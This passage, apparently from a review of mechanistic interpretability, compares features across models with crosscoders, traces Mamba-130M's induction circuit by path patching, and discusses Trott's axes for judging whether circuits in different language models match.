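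A feature can be exclusive to one model even if both models can represent the concept. Llama can presumably discuss Chinese politics, but it has no single direction that works as Qwen's does. The researchers also say that most features in the reserved partitions don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. When they trained the crosscoder three times from different seeds, the feature for alignment with the Party appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice.

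Because the researcher decides in advance how many features to reserve, this method can't measure how much two models have in common. It can find candidate differences, but not their causes. The compared models are all Transformers that were trained differently, and the training could easily have produced a political slant or a habit of refusing. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the cause. Connecting an exclusive feature to an architectural component would require models trained on the same data, such as Pythia and Mamba. It would also require comparing two copies of the same design trained from different random seeds, to show which features are exclusive even when the architecture is the same.

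### The induction circuit in Mamba

Comparing circuits can reveal more about components than comparing features, because it follows information from one component to the next. Wang and colleagues compared circuits for induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. Given C 3 F … C, for example, it should predict 3. A Transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers.

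They used path patching to find the corresponding parts of Mamba-130M. This interchange intervention lets a change reach the output only along chosen routes, while the rest of the network behaves as it did on the original input. They replaced the memory of one layer at a time with its contents from a sequence that had a different value in place of the 3. Replacing the memory in layer 17 (counting from 0) lowered the score of the right answer by 8 to 10 points, whether the two Cs were 8 or 128 tokens apart. An 8-point drop divides the odds of the right answer, relative to an answer whose score is unchanged, by about 3,000. Replacing the memory in layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had very little.

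They then looked inside layer 17 to find out how the information had entered its memory. The table gives the range of results for five distances between the two Cs.

| What they replaced in layer 17 | Position | Fall in the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution's output, from a sequence with another value | 3 | About 0 |
| Convolution's output, from a sequence with another value | F | 9.1 to 16.8 |
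| Convolution's input, from a sequence with another value | 3 | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Convolution's input, from a sequence with another key | C | 8.3 to 11.4 |
| Convolution's input, from a sequence with another key | 3 | −0.7 to 1.5 |

The convolution takes C and 3 from their own positions and combines them at F, one token later than necessary. The state space model then stores the combination. Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one pattern. They saw it again in a preliminary study of name completion, where information about each name entered the memory at the token just after it. Mamba could in theory store the value without the delay, and they don't know why it doesn't.

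Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all the small Mamba networks they could test, which had learned only artificial recall. Two groups therefore attributed nearly the same role to the convolution in networks that differed greatly in size, depth and training data. This is some of the best evidence that a component's role can recur across networks, though both groups studied Mamba. Koren and colleagues' simplified Mamba shows that recall doesn't require the delay.

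In the last row of the table, changing the key at the value's position hardly mattered. It should have mattered if a layer before 17 had already copied the key there, as in a Transformer, so Mamba-130M associates and retrieves mostly within one layer, as the small networks do. By contrast, Bick and colleagues found the two steps in different places in Falcon-Mamba, a much larger model, when it answered multiple-choice questions. Training on ordinary text can't explain the difference, because Mamba-130M also had that training. The difference may come from the model's size or from the distance between the pieces of information in those questions.

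Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The patching results support this conclusion at the level of "associate each token with the one before it, then look up the association". But they compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity. They also patched whole activations rather than SAE features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features that matched across the two models take part in matching circuits.

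### In what respect do two circuits match?

Whether two circuits count as the same depends on what one compares. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Sean Trott proposed five respects, or axes, in which a finding about one language model might hold for another:

- Functional: the components meet the same test of what they do.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they are in similar places in the network.
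- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar structures in the weights.

Trott tested part of this scheme on previous-token attention heads, which Transformers rely on for induction. He followed them through training in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from several seeds. The heads developed in very similar ways across seeds, but their positions varied more. In larger models, this kind of attention appeared earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. So even when the architecture is fixed, a researcher who knows when such a head will form may not know its position in the network.

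Mamba's convolution is functionally similar to a previous-token head, because both combine information about one token with information about the next. They differ in position and in their relations to other components. The head passes its result to another head in a later layer, while the convolution passes its result to the state space model in the same layer, one token late. Their weights have different forms, which leaves little to compare on the configurational axis. Wang and colleagues studied only fully trained models, so their results don't cover development.

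Two models with the same architecture can also match in one respect and differ in another. GPT-2 and Pythia, for instance, are both Transformers but seem to use different circuits for name completion. In Mamba, a convolution does the job of a previous-token head, but it is in the same layer that retrieves the answer. Someone who looked for it in an earlier layer, where a Transformer has its previous-token head, would miss it.
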